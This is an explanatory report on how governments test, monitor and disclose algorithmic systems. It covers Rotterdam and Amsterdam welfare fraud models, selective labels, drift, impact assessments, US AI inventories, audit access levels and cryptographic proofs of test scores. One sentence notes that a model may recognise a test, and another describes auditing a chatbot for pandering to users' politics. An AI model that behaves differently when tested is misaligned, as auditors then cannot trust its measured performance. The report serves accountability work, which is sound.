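Rotterdam used machine learning to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. Its model gave a risk score to each of about 30,000 people and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023). *Rotterdam Risk Scores* explains that the model used gradient boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. A high score could lead to an investigation, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

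The city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors criticised it. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED then used freedom of information law to obtain the code, the model and its training data. According to their story, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they rebuilt the system and found that it was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The investigation also depended on luck, because city officials had accidentally sent the reporters key information (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*).

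Anyone who has the model can score an invented person twice, changing only one detail, such as how well she speaks Dutch. If her score is higher when her Dutch is poor, the model penalises poor Dutch. Testers don't need to know who committed fraud to do this, and Rotterdam could have done it before launch. The model's accuracy is harder to establish. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell called it essentially "random guessing", according to Lighthouse Reports (2023), but testers could use the training data to measure accuracy only for people like those the city had chosen to investigate.

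Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a machine-learning model that selected welfare applications for closer review. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points, the city had analysed it for bias, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* calls it an "explainable boosting machine". Such a model largely adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff can see what raised a score.

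In early tests, Amsterdam's model unfairly singled out migrants and men. The city adjusted it by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. In a trial on real applications, the model still showed some biases, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and the Rainforest Journalism Fund carries a summary of their investigation. The reporters could examine what had happened because the city released several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

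The tests before the pilot therefore found one bias but did not prevent another. Reweighting balances a model on past cases, but new applicants may differ from them. A small test can also miss a large difference by chance. If a model wrongly flags 20 of 100 honest women and 20 of 100 honest men, the 95 per cent margin on the difference is about 11 percentage points, so a real gap of ten points could go unnoticed. Amsterdam discovered its problem because it treated the pilot as a test that the system could fail. In the register entry, the city promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

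### The people nobody investigates

Even a city that keeps every file has no record of whether the claimants it never investigated committed fraud. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (cited in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, 2024).

Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 claims and investigators find that 150 of the 500 are fraudulent. The office knows that 30 per cent of the flags were correct. How much fraud the model catches depends on the 9,500 claims that nobody investigated:

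| Fraud among claims not flagged | Fraudulent claims missed | Share of all fraud that the model catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 61% |
| 2% | 190 | 44% |
| 5% | 475 | 24% |

The same records are consistent with both a fairly good model and a poor one. The false positive rate is much less uncertain. It is between 3.6 and 3.7 per cent in every row, because nearly all the uninvestigated claims are honest. An office with these records can therefore learn quite a lot about the people it wrongly suspected but very little about the fraud it missed.

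The gap becomes more damaging when developers use the records to train a new model. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 5,000 claimants and a fraud rate of 4 per cent. Caseworkers have long distrusted the first neighbourhood, so they investigated 1,000 people there and found 40 cases of fraud. They investigated 100 people in the second and found 4. A developer who treats everyone who wasn't investigated as honest will calculate fraud rates of 0.8 and 0.08 per cent. The model will then score people in the first neighbourhood as ten times as likely to commit fraud. If the office uses those scores to decide whom to investigate, it will find still more fraud there, and developers will train the next model on those cases.

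A developer who uses only the investigated cases, as Rotterdam's did, would get the correct rate of 4 per cent for both neighbourhoods, but only because the caseworkers in the example chose people at random within each neighbourhood. If they had investigated people in the second neighbourhood only after a tip-off, its fraud rate would have looked too high.

The Dutch risk model for business support payments carried a similar danger. It approved low-risk applications without review by an official, and businesses received the money within five days. Once the government had caught a business abusing the scheme, an official checked all its later applications by hand. Unless someone also checks a sample of the automatic approvals, records from such a process will show abuse mainly among businesses that officials already suspected.

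### Ways to fill the gap

The most dependable remedy is to investigate some people at random. If the office in the example checks 300 of the 9,500 claims that the model did not flag and finds six cases of fraud, it can estimate that 2 per cent of all the unflagged claims, or about 190, are fraudulent. The 95 per cent range is wide, from about 70 to 410 claims, but the office still knows far more than it did before. The range means that the model catches between 27 and 68 per cent of all fraud.

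If investigators had checked 300 flagged claims instead of 300 random ones, they would have found about 90 cases of fraud rather than six. The random check also puts 294 honest people through an investigation for the sake of the statistics. The law may require grounds for suspicion before an official carries out something as intrusive as a home visit, and random selection provides none. The office could limit its random sample to document checks, but it would then miss fraud that only a visit would reveal. Courts are more constrained, because a judge cannot release dangerous defendants at random to find out how many would reoffend.

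Appeals cost the office little extra, since the tribunal hears them anyway. They could also have given Michigan an early warning. The state auditor found that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with a confirmation of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But few people appealed. Judging by the review's figures, appeals settled only about 7 per cent of the fraud findings. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and many learned of the accusation too late because the agency hadn't notified them properly. Appeals also tend to bring out new facts, so a successful one doesn't always mean that the official misjudged the evidence available at the time.

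An office can also learn from differences between its caseworkers. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 claims to each of two caseworkers. The first investigates 100 and finds 30 cases of fraud, while the second investigates 300 and finds 42. Because the two sets of claims should be similar, the second caseworker's 200 extra investigations found about 12 extra cases, which suggests a fraud rate of 6 per cent among claims that only the stricter caseworker would check.

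This comparison needs no extra investigations, but it assumes that both caseworkers are equally good at detecting fraud and that the stricter one would have checked every claim the other checked. It provides no information about the 700 claims that neither would check. Random assignment may also mean giving difficult claims to inexperienced staff, and employment or data protection law may restrict how the office compares named employees.

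### Drift

A system can become less accurate through drift, even if nobody changes it. Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in how those cases relate to the right answer. Suppose a model makes errors on 1 per cent of typed claims and 8 per cent of scanned ones. If the share of scanned claims rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the overall error rate rises from 1.35 to 2.4 per cent. The office could detect this kind of drift by counting the scanned claims, without knowing the right answers.

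Other drift can't be detected from the incoming claims alone. If the government lets claimants earn more before they lose benefits, the claims may look the same while some of the model's answers become wrong. To detect such errors, the office must have someone decide a sample of recent claims from scratch. An increase in the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent would double the number of people harmed, but an office would need to check about 1,100 claims from before the change and 1,100 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At 100 checks a month, the second sample alone would take 11 months.

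*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March, collects the difficulties practitioners face in monitoring AI systems already in use. It draws on 87 publications and three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It distinguishes six things to monitor: whether the system still does its job, whether the service stays available, how people interact with the system, its security, its compliance with rules and its wider effects on society.

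Participants wanted trusted guidelines on what to monitor and how. Some asked whether anyone had established a baseline, without which an office can't tell that performance has fallen. The correct answers needed to check a live system often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. Logs may be scattered across several systems, and vendors add features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Staff also use AI services through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

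Addressing some of these obstacles can make others worse. An office needs detailed logs to reconstruct an error, but the logs may contain claimants' medical or financial details. People can check outputs more carefully than software can, but may not keep up with a system that handles thousands of cases a day. Participants also mentioned the cost of monitoring and the lack of incentives to report incidents. Rao and colleagues concentrate on generative AI and mostly report what practitioners think, so the paper usefully lists problems but doesn't show how common each one is or which monitoring methods work.

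The most practical step for a benefits office may be to decide, before launch, how large an increase in errors over its original test results would lead it to suspend the system, and to keep those results as a baseline. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away bad results once caseworkers have come to depend on the tool.

### What complaints and incident reports can show

A complaint, like a red team's finding, can show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs. To work out a rate, the office also needs to know how many times it used the system. If complaints about an assistant rise from 40 to 80 in a year while its use grows from 10,000 to 40,000 cases, the complaint rate has fallen from 4 to 2 per 1,000.

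Even with a count of uses, the office needs to know how many of the affected people complain. If *N* is the number of uses, *e* the error rate and *r* the share of errors that lead to a complaint, then

$$\text{complaints} = N \times e \times r$$

Fifty complaints from 10,000 uses would mean 500 errors if one affected person in ten complained, but 5,000 if only one in a hundred did. The office can estimate the share of affected people who complain by contacting a random sample of people and finding out who suffered an error and who reported it.

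People often don't complain because they don't know that anything has happened. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that, according to auditors, welfare recipients in Rotterdam could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Others don't complain because they benefit from the mistake. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that government inspectors considered the most serious error in OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, to be that it underestimated the risk. An offender whose score is too low has no reason to object. Individuals also can't see small differences between groups. If a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest women and 4 per cent of honest men, no woman can tell from her own case that the rates differ.

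Public databases of AI incidents are also filtered by what the press covers. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". The AI Incident Database, for example, holds a Guardian article about the first review of MiDAS. The database is a good place for an agency to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, but the number of entries depends as much on journalists' interests as on the safety of different systems.

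A sudden change in a system's results can be a valuable warning of errors. Michigan recorded more than 26,000 cases of unemployment fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). Actual fraud probably hadn't risen that much in a year. The agency couldn't tell from the total how many findings were wrong, but checking a random sample of 100 files would have given it a rough estimate within weeks, long before it finished reviewing more than 60,000.

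### Whether to predict at all

Some critics think that better monitoring would not fix many of these systems. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan question the legitimacy of tools that make decisions about individuals by optimising predictive accuracy, and argue that such tools fail in recurring ways. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) trace common problems to how developers formulate the task and to flaws in their data. They propose questions for an agency to answer when deciding whether to build a tool. Gilman (2026) argues in *Code and Consequences* that welfare fraud-detection systems are opaque and draw on historical biases against poor people.

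The Rotterdam and Amsterdam models fit this criticism well. Both were trained on past cases that may not have represented the people they would later score, and both treated groups differently. Amsterdam is the harder case for defenders of prediction, because the city took fairness seriously from the start and still could not make its model work. Michigan offers less support for the criticism. MiDAS applied rules and did not make predictions, so a ban on machine learning would not have prevented any of its 44,000 reversed findings.

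Defenders reply that officials without such tools make mistakes too. Researchers have long compared human judgement with statistical prediction, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites work on parole in Illinois from 1928. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had switched off automatic fraud findings, administrative judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency's decisions that came before them, though people tend to appeal the decisions they think are wrong. Removing a system also has drawbacks. The Netherlands Court of Audit points out that when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

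The computer had started every case that Michigan's investigators handled, and staff could apply the same faulty rules, so the 44 per cent reversal rate for those cases does not measure unaided human error. Because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, the difference between 44 and 85 per cent also does not show how much they helped.

The reply is a good reason to measure officials' errors, but it doesn't show that a particular model makes fewer. An agency needs error rates for both the model and its officials on the same kind of claim, and it should have to produce them if it wants to use the model on people who can't go to another provider. It should also consider options besides a model and a caseworker's hunch. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) cites Johnson and Zhang's comparison of algorithms and simple categories as ways of deciding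 whom US social programmes should help first.

For fraud checks, the simplest alternative is a random draw. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of flagged claims were fraudulent, compared with about 3.4 per cent of all claims if the random check was right. The model therefore found fraud nearly nine times as often as a random draw would have. If only 2 per cent of flagged claims had been fraudulent, the same share as among unflagged claims, the office would have had little reason to keep the model. A random draw would have found about as much fraud for the same number of investigations, given every neighbourhood the same chance of a check, and let the office estimate how much fraud there was.

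## Impact assessments, inventories and other self-reports

Auditors and investigative reporters examine few government AI systems. Most of what outsiders know about the rest comes from the agencies, which score their own projects, list the systems they use and report which safeguards they have in place.

### Canada's risk score

A Canadian federal department that wants to automate an administrative decision must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that produces a risk score. The Government of Canada (2025) applies this rule to any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports such a decision about a client. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum number of points for each area:

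| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automation | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, checking the data and setting up an appeal process. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of these mitigation points, which in practice means 62, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

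- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 per cent or more.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials triage claims gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Twenty-nine is only 38 per cent of the 77 available points, so the department gets no deduction. Thirty is 18 per cent of 169, which puts the system in Level I. (The department may have used an earlier version of the questionnaire with different maximums, but its published result is also Level I.)

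At that level the department did not have to arrange a peer review, give notice or carry out Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects different groups. Higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement in decisions. At every level, the department must consult its lawyers before development starts, test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions.

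One mitigation point can change a model's level when its score is near a boundary. Suppose a benefits office gives its fraud model a raw score of 90, or 53 per cent. With 61 mitigation points, the model is in Level III. A 62nd point lowers the score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and moves the model to Level II. The office could earn this deduction with no points for consultation, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points.

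### A score for answers

Officials can calculate a system's score without running it. Two fraud models with false positive rates of 2 and 20 per cent would receive the same score if officials gave the same answers about them. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada's process, like similar tools from Dubai and Ghana, relies on self-assessment.

Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that a department can get a lower risk score by knowing less about its system. If the benefits office didn't know the answers behind 10 of its 90 risk points, its score would fall to 80, or 47 per cent, and its model would move from Level III to Level II. NIST's framework warns against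 inferring that a risk is low because nobody can measure it.

The questionnaire is much easier to defend as a way to decide how much scrutiny a project needs. A department completes it at the start of the design phase, when it has to make that decision but has no system to test. A tool that can stop a disabled person's income deserves more scrutiny than one that sorts incoming post, even if the post-sorting tool makes more mistakes. Answers about who is affected and whether the decision can be reversed are good evidence for this. The department must complete the questionnaire again before launch and publish the results, so an outsider who knows the programme can dispute an answer.

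A sorting tool's most harmful error is putting a dangerous project in the lowest level, because the project then does not get the peer review that might have exposed the mistake. The government could check for such errors cheaply by having officials from another department rescore a random sample of Level I projects.

### What US agencies must do

The United States sorts federal AI uses into two classes, high-impact and everything else, without a score. For high-impact uses, OMB requires seven minimum practices in M-25-21:

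- testing before deployment, designed to reflect expected real-world results
- a written impact assessment
- monitoring for faults and harm once the system is in use
- training for the staff who operate it
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate.

In the impact assessment, the agency must compare the expected benefits with its existing process, describe the data, and consider costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. An official then signs to accept the risk, so there is a record of who accepted it if the system later harms people.

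OMB does not set a maximum error rate. Agencies must have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs below "an appropriate level", but the memorandum doesn't define that level. A benefits office could therefore complete all seven practices with a fraud model that wrongly flags one in five honest claimants, as long as an official signed off.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. Pilot programs are exempt if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer, though the agency must still follow the practices where practicable.

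OMB's definition of AI also leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, so none of the seven practices would apply to a federal version of MiDAS, the system that produced Michigan's false fraud findings. Canada's directive would cover it, because the directive isn't limited to systems that use machine learning.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or safely stop using the system. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

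The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, such as helping to review colonoscopies. It retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, and said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short of the standards.

NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that it was still developing the monitoring and had not completed an independent review. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an established appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Readers could see these gaps because the inventories had a separate field for each practice instead of a single box marked "compliant".

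The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted an update nor replied. Homeland Security, which uses an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and try to match their faces against a database, had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain its silence. The public had no way to find out whether the department had tested the app thoroughly.

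FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy. The waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, but the tool didn't need a waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some agencies added details around the deadline, so the share may have fallen since. Even a complete entry can go out of date, because an agency that recorded human oversight in April may no longer have the staff to provide it. In October, Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture had called human oversight untenable because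 of cuts.

### Leaving the high-impact class

An agency can also avoid the seven practices by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. Around the deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Both decisions may be correct. An assistant that drafts emails, for example, is unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

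Other cases are harder to accept. Brookings matched entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 207 that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, under an earlier version of the rules. Agencies did not class 32 of these as high-impact in 2025. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) used a different matching method and found that 44 of 272 were no longer in the stricter category. By either count, about one in six were no longer subject to the stricter duties. Most of those identified in the 2026 paper gave either no reason for the change or a template sentence.

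In more than half of Brookings' cases, the agency's reason was that the AI output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded uses included tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. A person presumably decides what to do about each threat, but an agent may never reach one that the tool puts at the bottom of a long list.

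FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the 2025 inventory also has a category, with 110 entries, for uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Canada's wording, "make or support", is close to that test. This wording would cover more systems and so create more paperwork, but Canada's four levels let departments keep the duties light for minor systems.

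The disagreement is likely to continue. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported in August that the Office of Personnel Management considers tools that help evaluate job applicants unlikely to be high-impact.

### Comparing one inventory with the next

Every agency except the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must publish a list of its AI uses at least once a year. The combined inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Some of this fivefold growth comes from fuller reporting rather than greater use of AI. NASA went from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, more than a quarter of that year's total increase, and told FedScoop that it had started listing research projects it previously left out.

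Counts for a single agency can differ too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that Veterans Affairs had disclosed 174 high-impact tools in development or operation, while GovExec (2026) reported in April that the department accounted for 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses. The two outlets may have used different versions of the inventory or counted different stages of development.

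Following one system from year to year is harder still, because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often rename their systems. Das and colleagues had to compare titles and descriptions by computer and then check likely matches by hand. They linked 1,332 pairs of entries between 2024 and 2025, but an entry without a match could be a new system or an old one under another name.

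Das and colleagues also looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both years. One agency supplied 89 per cent of the answers that were new in 2025, and another accounted for 84 per cent of the answers that disappeared. A change in the government-wide total can therefore reflect a change in one agency's paperwork. Agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five high-impact uses, although OMB requires it. They recommend permanent identification numbers, a reason for every reclassification and a way to distinguish different kinds of missing answer.

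Some inventory answers are filled in but reveal almost nothing. The Philadelphia Inquirer found an FBI tool whose output the inventory described only as "text". Das and colleagues note that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had earlier found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories.

The problem also occurs outside the United States. Das and colleagues cite research that found registers across 72 countries rarely request information about risks, appeals or external evaluation. They also cite research that found Dutch organisations disclosed information selectively and managed their registers unevenly. In the UK, some councils are piloting the national Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for describing the AI they use.

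### What an entry can establish

An inventory entry is reasonable evidence that a system exists, because an agency has little reason to invent one. It can also identify the responsible office and put the agency publicly on record as saying it took a particular step. If a benefits office reports that it tested its fraud model in March, a claimant's lawyer can ask to see the test, and an auditor can find out whether it took place.

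Readers cannot tell from the statement "testing complete" how often a model fails. One office might have tested its model on 50 honest claims and another on 3,000, with no claim wrongly flagged in either test. By the rule of three, the first model's false positive rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, and the second's only about 0.1 per cent, yet the two entries would look the same. Readers could tell them apart if each entry also gave the number of cases, who chose them, how the office established the right answers, and how many errors of each kind it found. The figures would still be the office's own, but specific enough for somebody else to test.

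### The Pentagon's 378 uses

The Pentagon doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so the public depends on overseers for even a count. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, gives a total of 378 reported uses as of February. GAO examined several in more detail, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. The total alone doesn't show how many uses could contribute to a decision to use force.

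The Pentagon calls its approach to AI safety and trustworthiness Responsible AI. Its 2022 plan divides the work into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer provides guidance and oversight, while the military services and defence agencies must carry out the plan with their own staff and money. GAO found problems with collaboration and the workforce. It recommended that the officer define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum meant to resolve Responsible AI issues, and act to meet staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar issues.

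These findings concern management and do not measure how often a target recognition system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. They still affect how much weight the Pentagon's own assurances deserve, because a department short of qualified staff will struggle to check 378 systems. It is also under pressure to move faster, because its January 2026 strategy puts speed first. In August 2025, the department moved the AI officer, who had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

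*GAO Unveils Framework to Assess AI Competitiveness* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GAO has counted 94 government-wide requirements related to federal AI adoption and ten executive branch groups that oversee it. A civilian agency could satisfy many such requirements by appointing an official or publishing a plan, without measuring an error rate.

### UK councils without common measures

Local government has less money and fewer specialists than a national ministry. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in governing or using AI across the UK public sector.

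The study focuses on local councils and uses services for children with special educational needs and disabilities as its case study. The 17 interviewees included practitioners, national policymakers and people from the third sector. The interviews took place between June and August 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes each.

The interviewees said there were no standard measures of AI's benefits or harms. Councils usually counted hours saved, which are hard to convert into money. They rarely discussed error rates, complaints, near misses or differences between groups. Lyu and colleagues conclude that councils were buying tools because they were anxious about falling behind, without rigorously comparing costs and benefits.

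Interviewees also said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT, sometimes with sensitive case notes. A register of approved systems would not show this use. One interviewee described a social worker who used Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary was completely different from the original. If she had not read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

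The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals from other participants, and they call the findings illustrative, not representative. Seventeen interviews can't establish how many councils lack measures or how often summaries go wrong. But the social worker's case suggests an inexpensive first step: a council could ask staff to record how many summaries they check against the original and how many they correct. If staff corrected 12 of 400 checked summaries, the council would know that at least 3 per cent of them contained an error, but not how many errors staff had missed.

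## Making results checkable by outsiders

An agency that buys a model often can't look inside it. Suppose a vendor offers a benefits office a fraud model, with a test report that gives a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, but won't share the code or the training data. Even if the vendor did its sums correctly, the report leaves several things unchecked:

- The version. The vendor may have tested a large model and installed a cheaper one. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, point out that better systems can cost more to run, which gives providers a reason to make the switch.
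- The data. A rate measured on complete, typed claims is a poor guide to scanned claims with missing pages.
- The settings. If the vendor tested the model with a cut-off of 0.9 and the office uses 0.7, the office will wrongly flag more people.
- The missing runs. Suppose a chatbot answers 75 per cent of questions correctly and the vendor tests it on ten different sets of 200 questions. The best of the ten scores will average almost 80 per cent, and the vendor can publish that one alone.

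### What each level of access allows

How many of these doubts an auditor can settle depends on what the vendor lets the auditor see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these levels:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own inputs | Error rates on chosen cases, and the existence of some faults |
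| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | The same, with a more efficient search for faults |
| White-box | The whole model, including the right to train it further | Weaknesses under the strongest attacks, some of what the model has learned, and whether more training revives abilities the developer tried to remove |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Where a fault came from, and what the developer knew about it |

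Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Estimating an average error rate requires only fairly mild ones. By the rule of three, if a system wrongly flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen honest claims, that is good evidence that its false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. But it is very weak evidence about whether there is a fault that appears only when a claim contains one particular phrase. An auditor with white-box access can search for such a phrase much more efficiently by calculating how small changes to the input would alter the output.

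An auditor with black-box access can test whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics only by comparing the answers it gives to people who describe themselves as conservative or liberal. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal signals. If the classifier can't do it, Casper and colleagues would count that as stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. But the classifier might also fail because it is a poor one, and the researchers describe such methods as imperfect.

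For a fraud model, the vendor's records may be more useful to outside reviewers than the model's weights. The records would show whether the model was trained on past investigations, as Rotterdam's was, and how many test runs the vendor never published.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any type of model, produces evidence about the specific system under audit and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because a model may recognise a test, and the auditor's questions may not resemble real ones.

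Vendors object to deeper access because an auditor might leak trade secrets. A leaked fraud model would also let fraudsters practise against it, and the training data may contain other people's benefit files. Casper and colleagues suggest three safeguards:

- An auditor can work remotely through an interface that runs any analysis on the model but never releases a copy. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer's system then runs them on the real ones.
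- An auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on a similar principle.
- Contracts and professional rules can make auditors liable for leaks, as they do in finance.

The remote interface is still hard to design, since some outputs that look harmless would let a user reconstruct the model's weights. These measures also do not fully answer the privacy objection, because an inspector in a locked room can still read claimants' files. The office may only need totals, such as the number of training cases from each district. Cryptography offers a way to check these totals and test scores without showing anyone the files or the model.

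### A cryptographic proof of a test score

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. South and colleagues apply this to the testing of a model:

1. The vendor translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that any honest run must satisfy. It also publishes a hash of the model's weights, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the code.
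2. The vendor or an auditor chooses the test cases, and the vendor runs the model on them in the normal way.
3. For each case, the vendor generates a proof that a model with that hash turned this input into this output.
4. The vendor publishes the proofs together, or combines them into one proof of the overall score. Anyone can check a proof without seeing the weights.
5. Once the model is in use, the office can challenge any answer. The vendor then has to prove that a model with the same hash produced it.

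The last step checks that the vendor has installed the same model it tested. The office needs to challenge only a random sample of answers. If the vendor uses a cheaper model for 5 per cent of claims, 59 random challenges give a 95 per cent chance of catching the substitution at least once. The vendor can answer immediately and supply the proof later, so the check need not delay a claimant.

Publishing every proof lets outsiders look for problems that the original test ignored, such as lower accuracy for one group. It also reveals the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. If the vendor publishes only a proof of the overall score, the answers stay secret, but outsiders can't see differences between groups. An office that chooses to publish only the overall proof should require a separate proven score for each group it cares about.

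Generating proofs takes far longer than running the model:

| Type of model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

At these speeds, a vendor could prove the results of a tiny random forest on 3,000 claims in under two and a half hours. Proving 3,000 one-word answers from the language model would take about 97 days, unless the vendor used several machines at once. That model was also tiny compared with commercial language models, which have billions of parameters.

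*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to training. The developer publishes hashes of its training data, trains the model and proves that the final weights came from training on that data. An outsider can then propose any calculation on the data or the weights. The developer runs it, publishes the answer and proves that it used the same data and weights as before. A benefits office could use this to find out how many of the training cases came from each district.

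Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several such audits on small image classifiers and a film recommender:

- Checking whether the recommender had pushed a film down its rankings cost $0.42 for an answer accurate to within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within 1 point.
- Checking 1,020 training images for copyright infringement, or counting the demographic groups in them, cost $108.
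- Training the recommender twice, to see how a change in its inputs would alter its suggestions, cost $8,456.

They compare the last figure with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison is too favorable to the method, because auditing a film recommender is a much smaller task than auditing a company of that size. The developer also has to reveal the model's general design, but not its weights.

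### Proofs for large language models

Until recently, nobody could apply this to the models that agencies buy. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to produce a proof for a single token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters, and calls such methods impractical for production. As late as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive.

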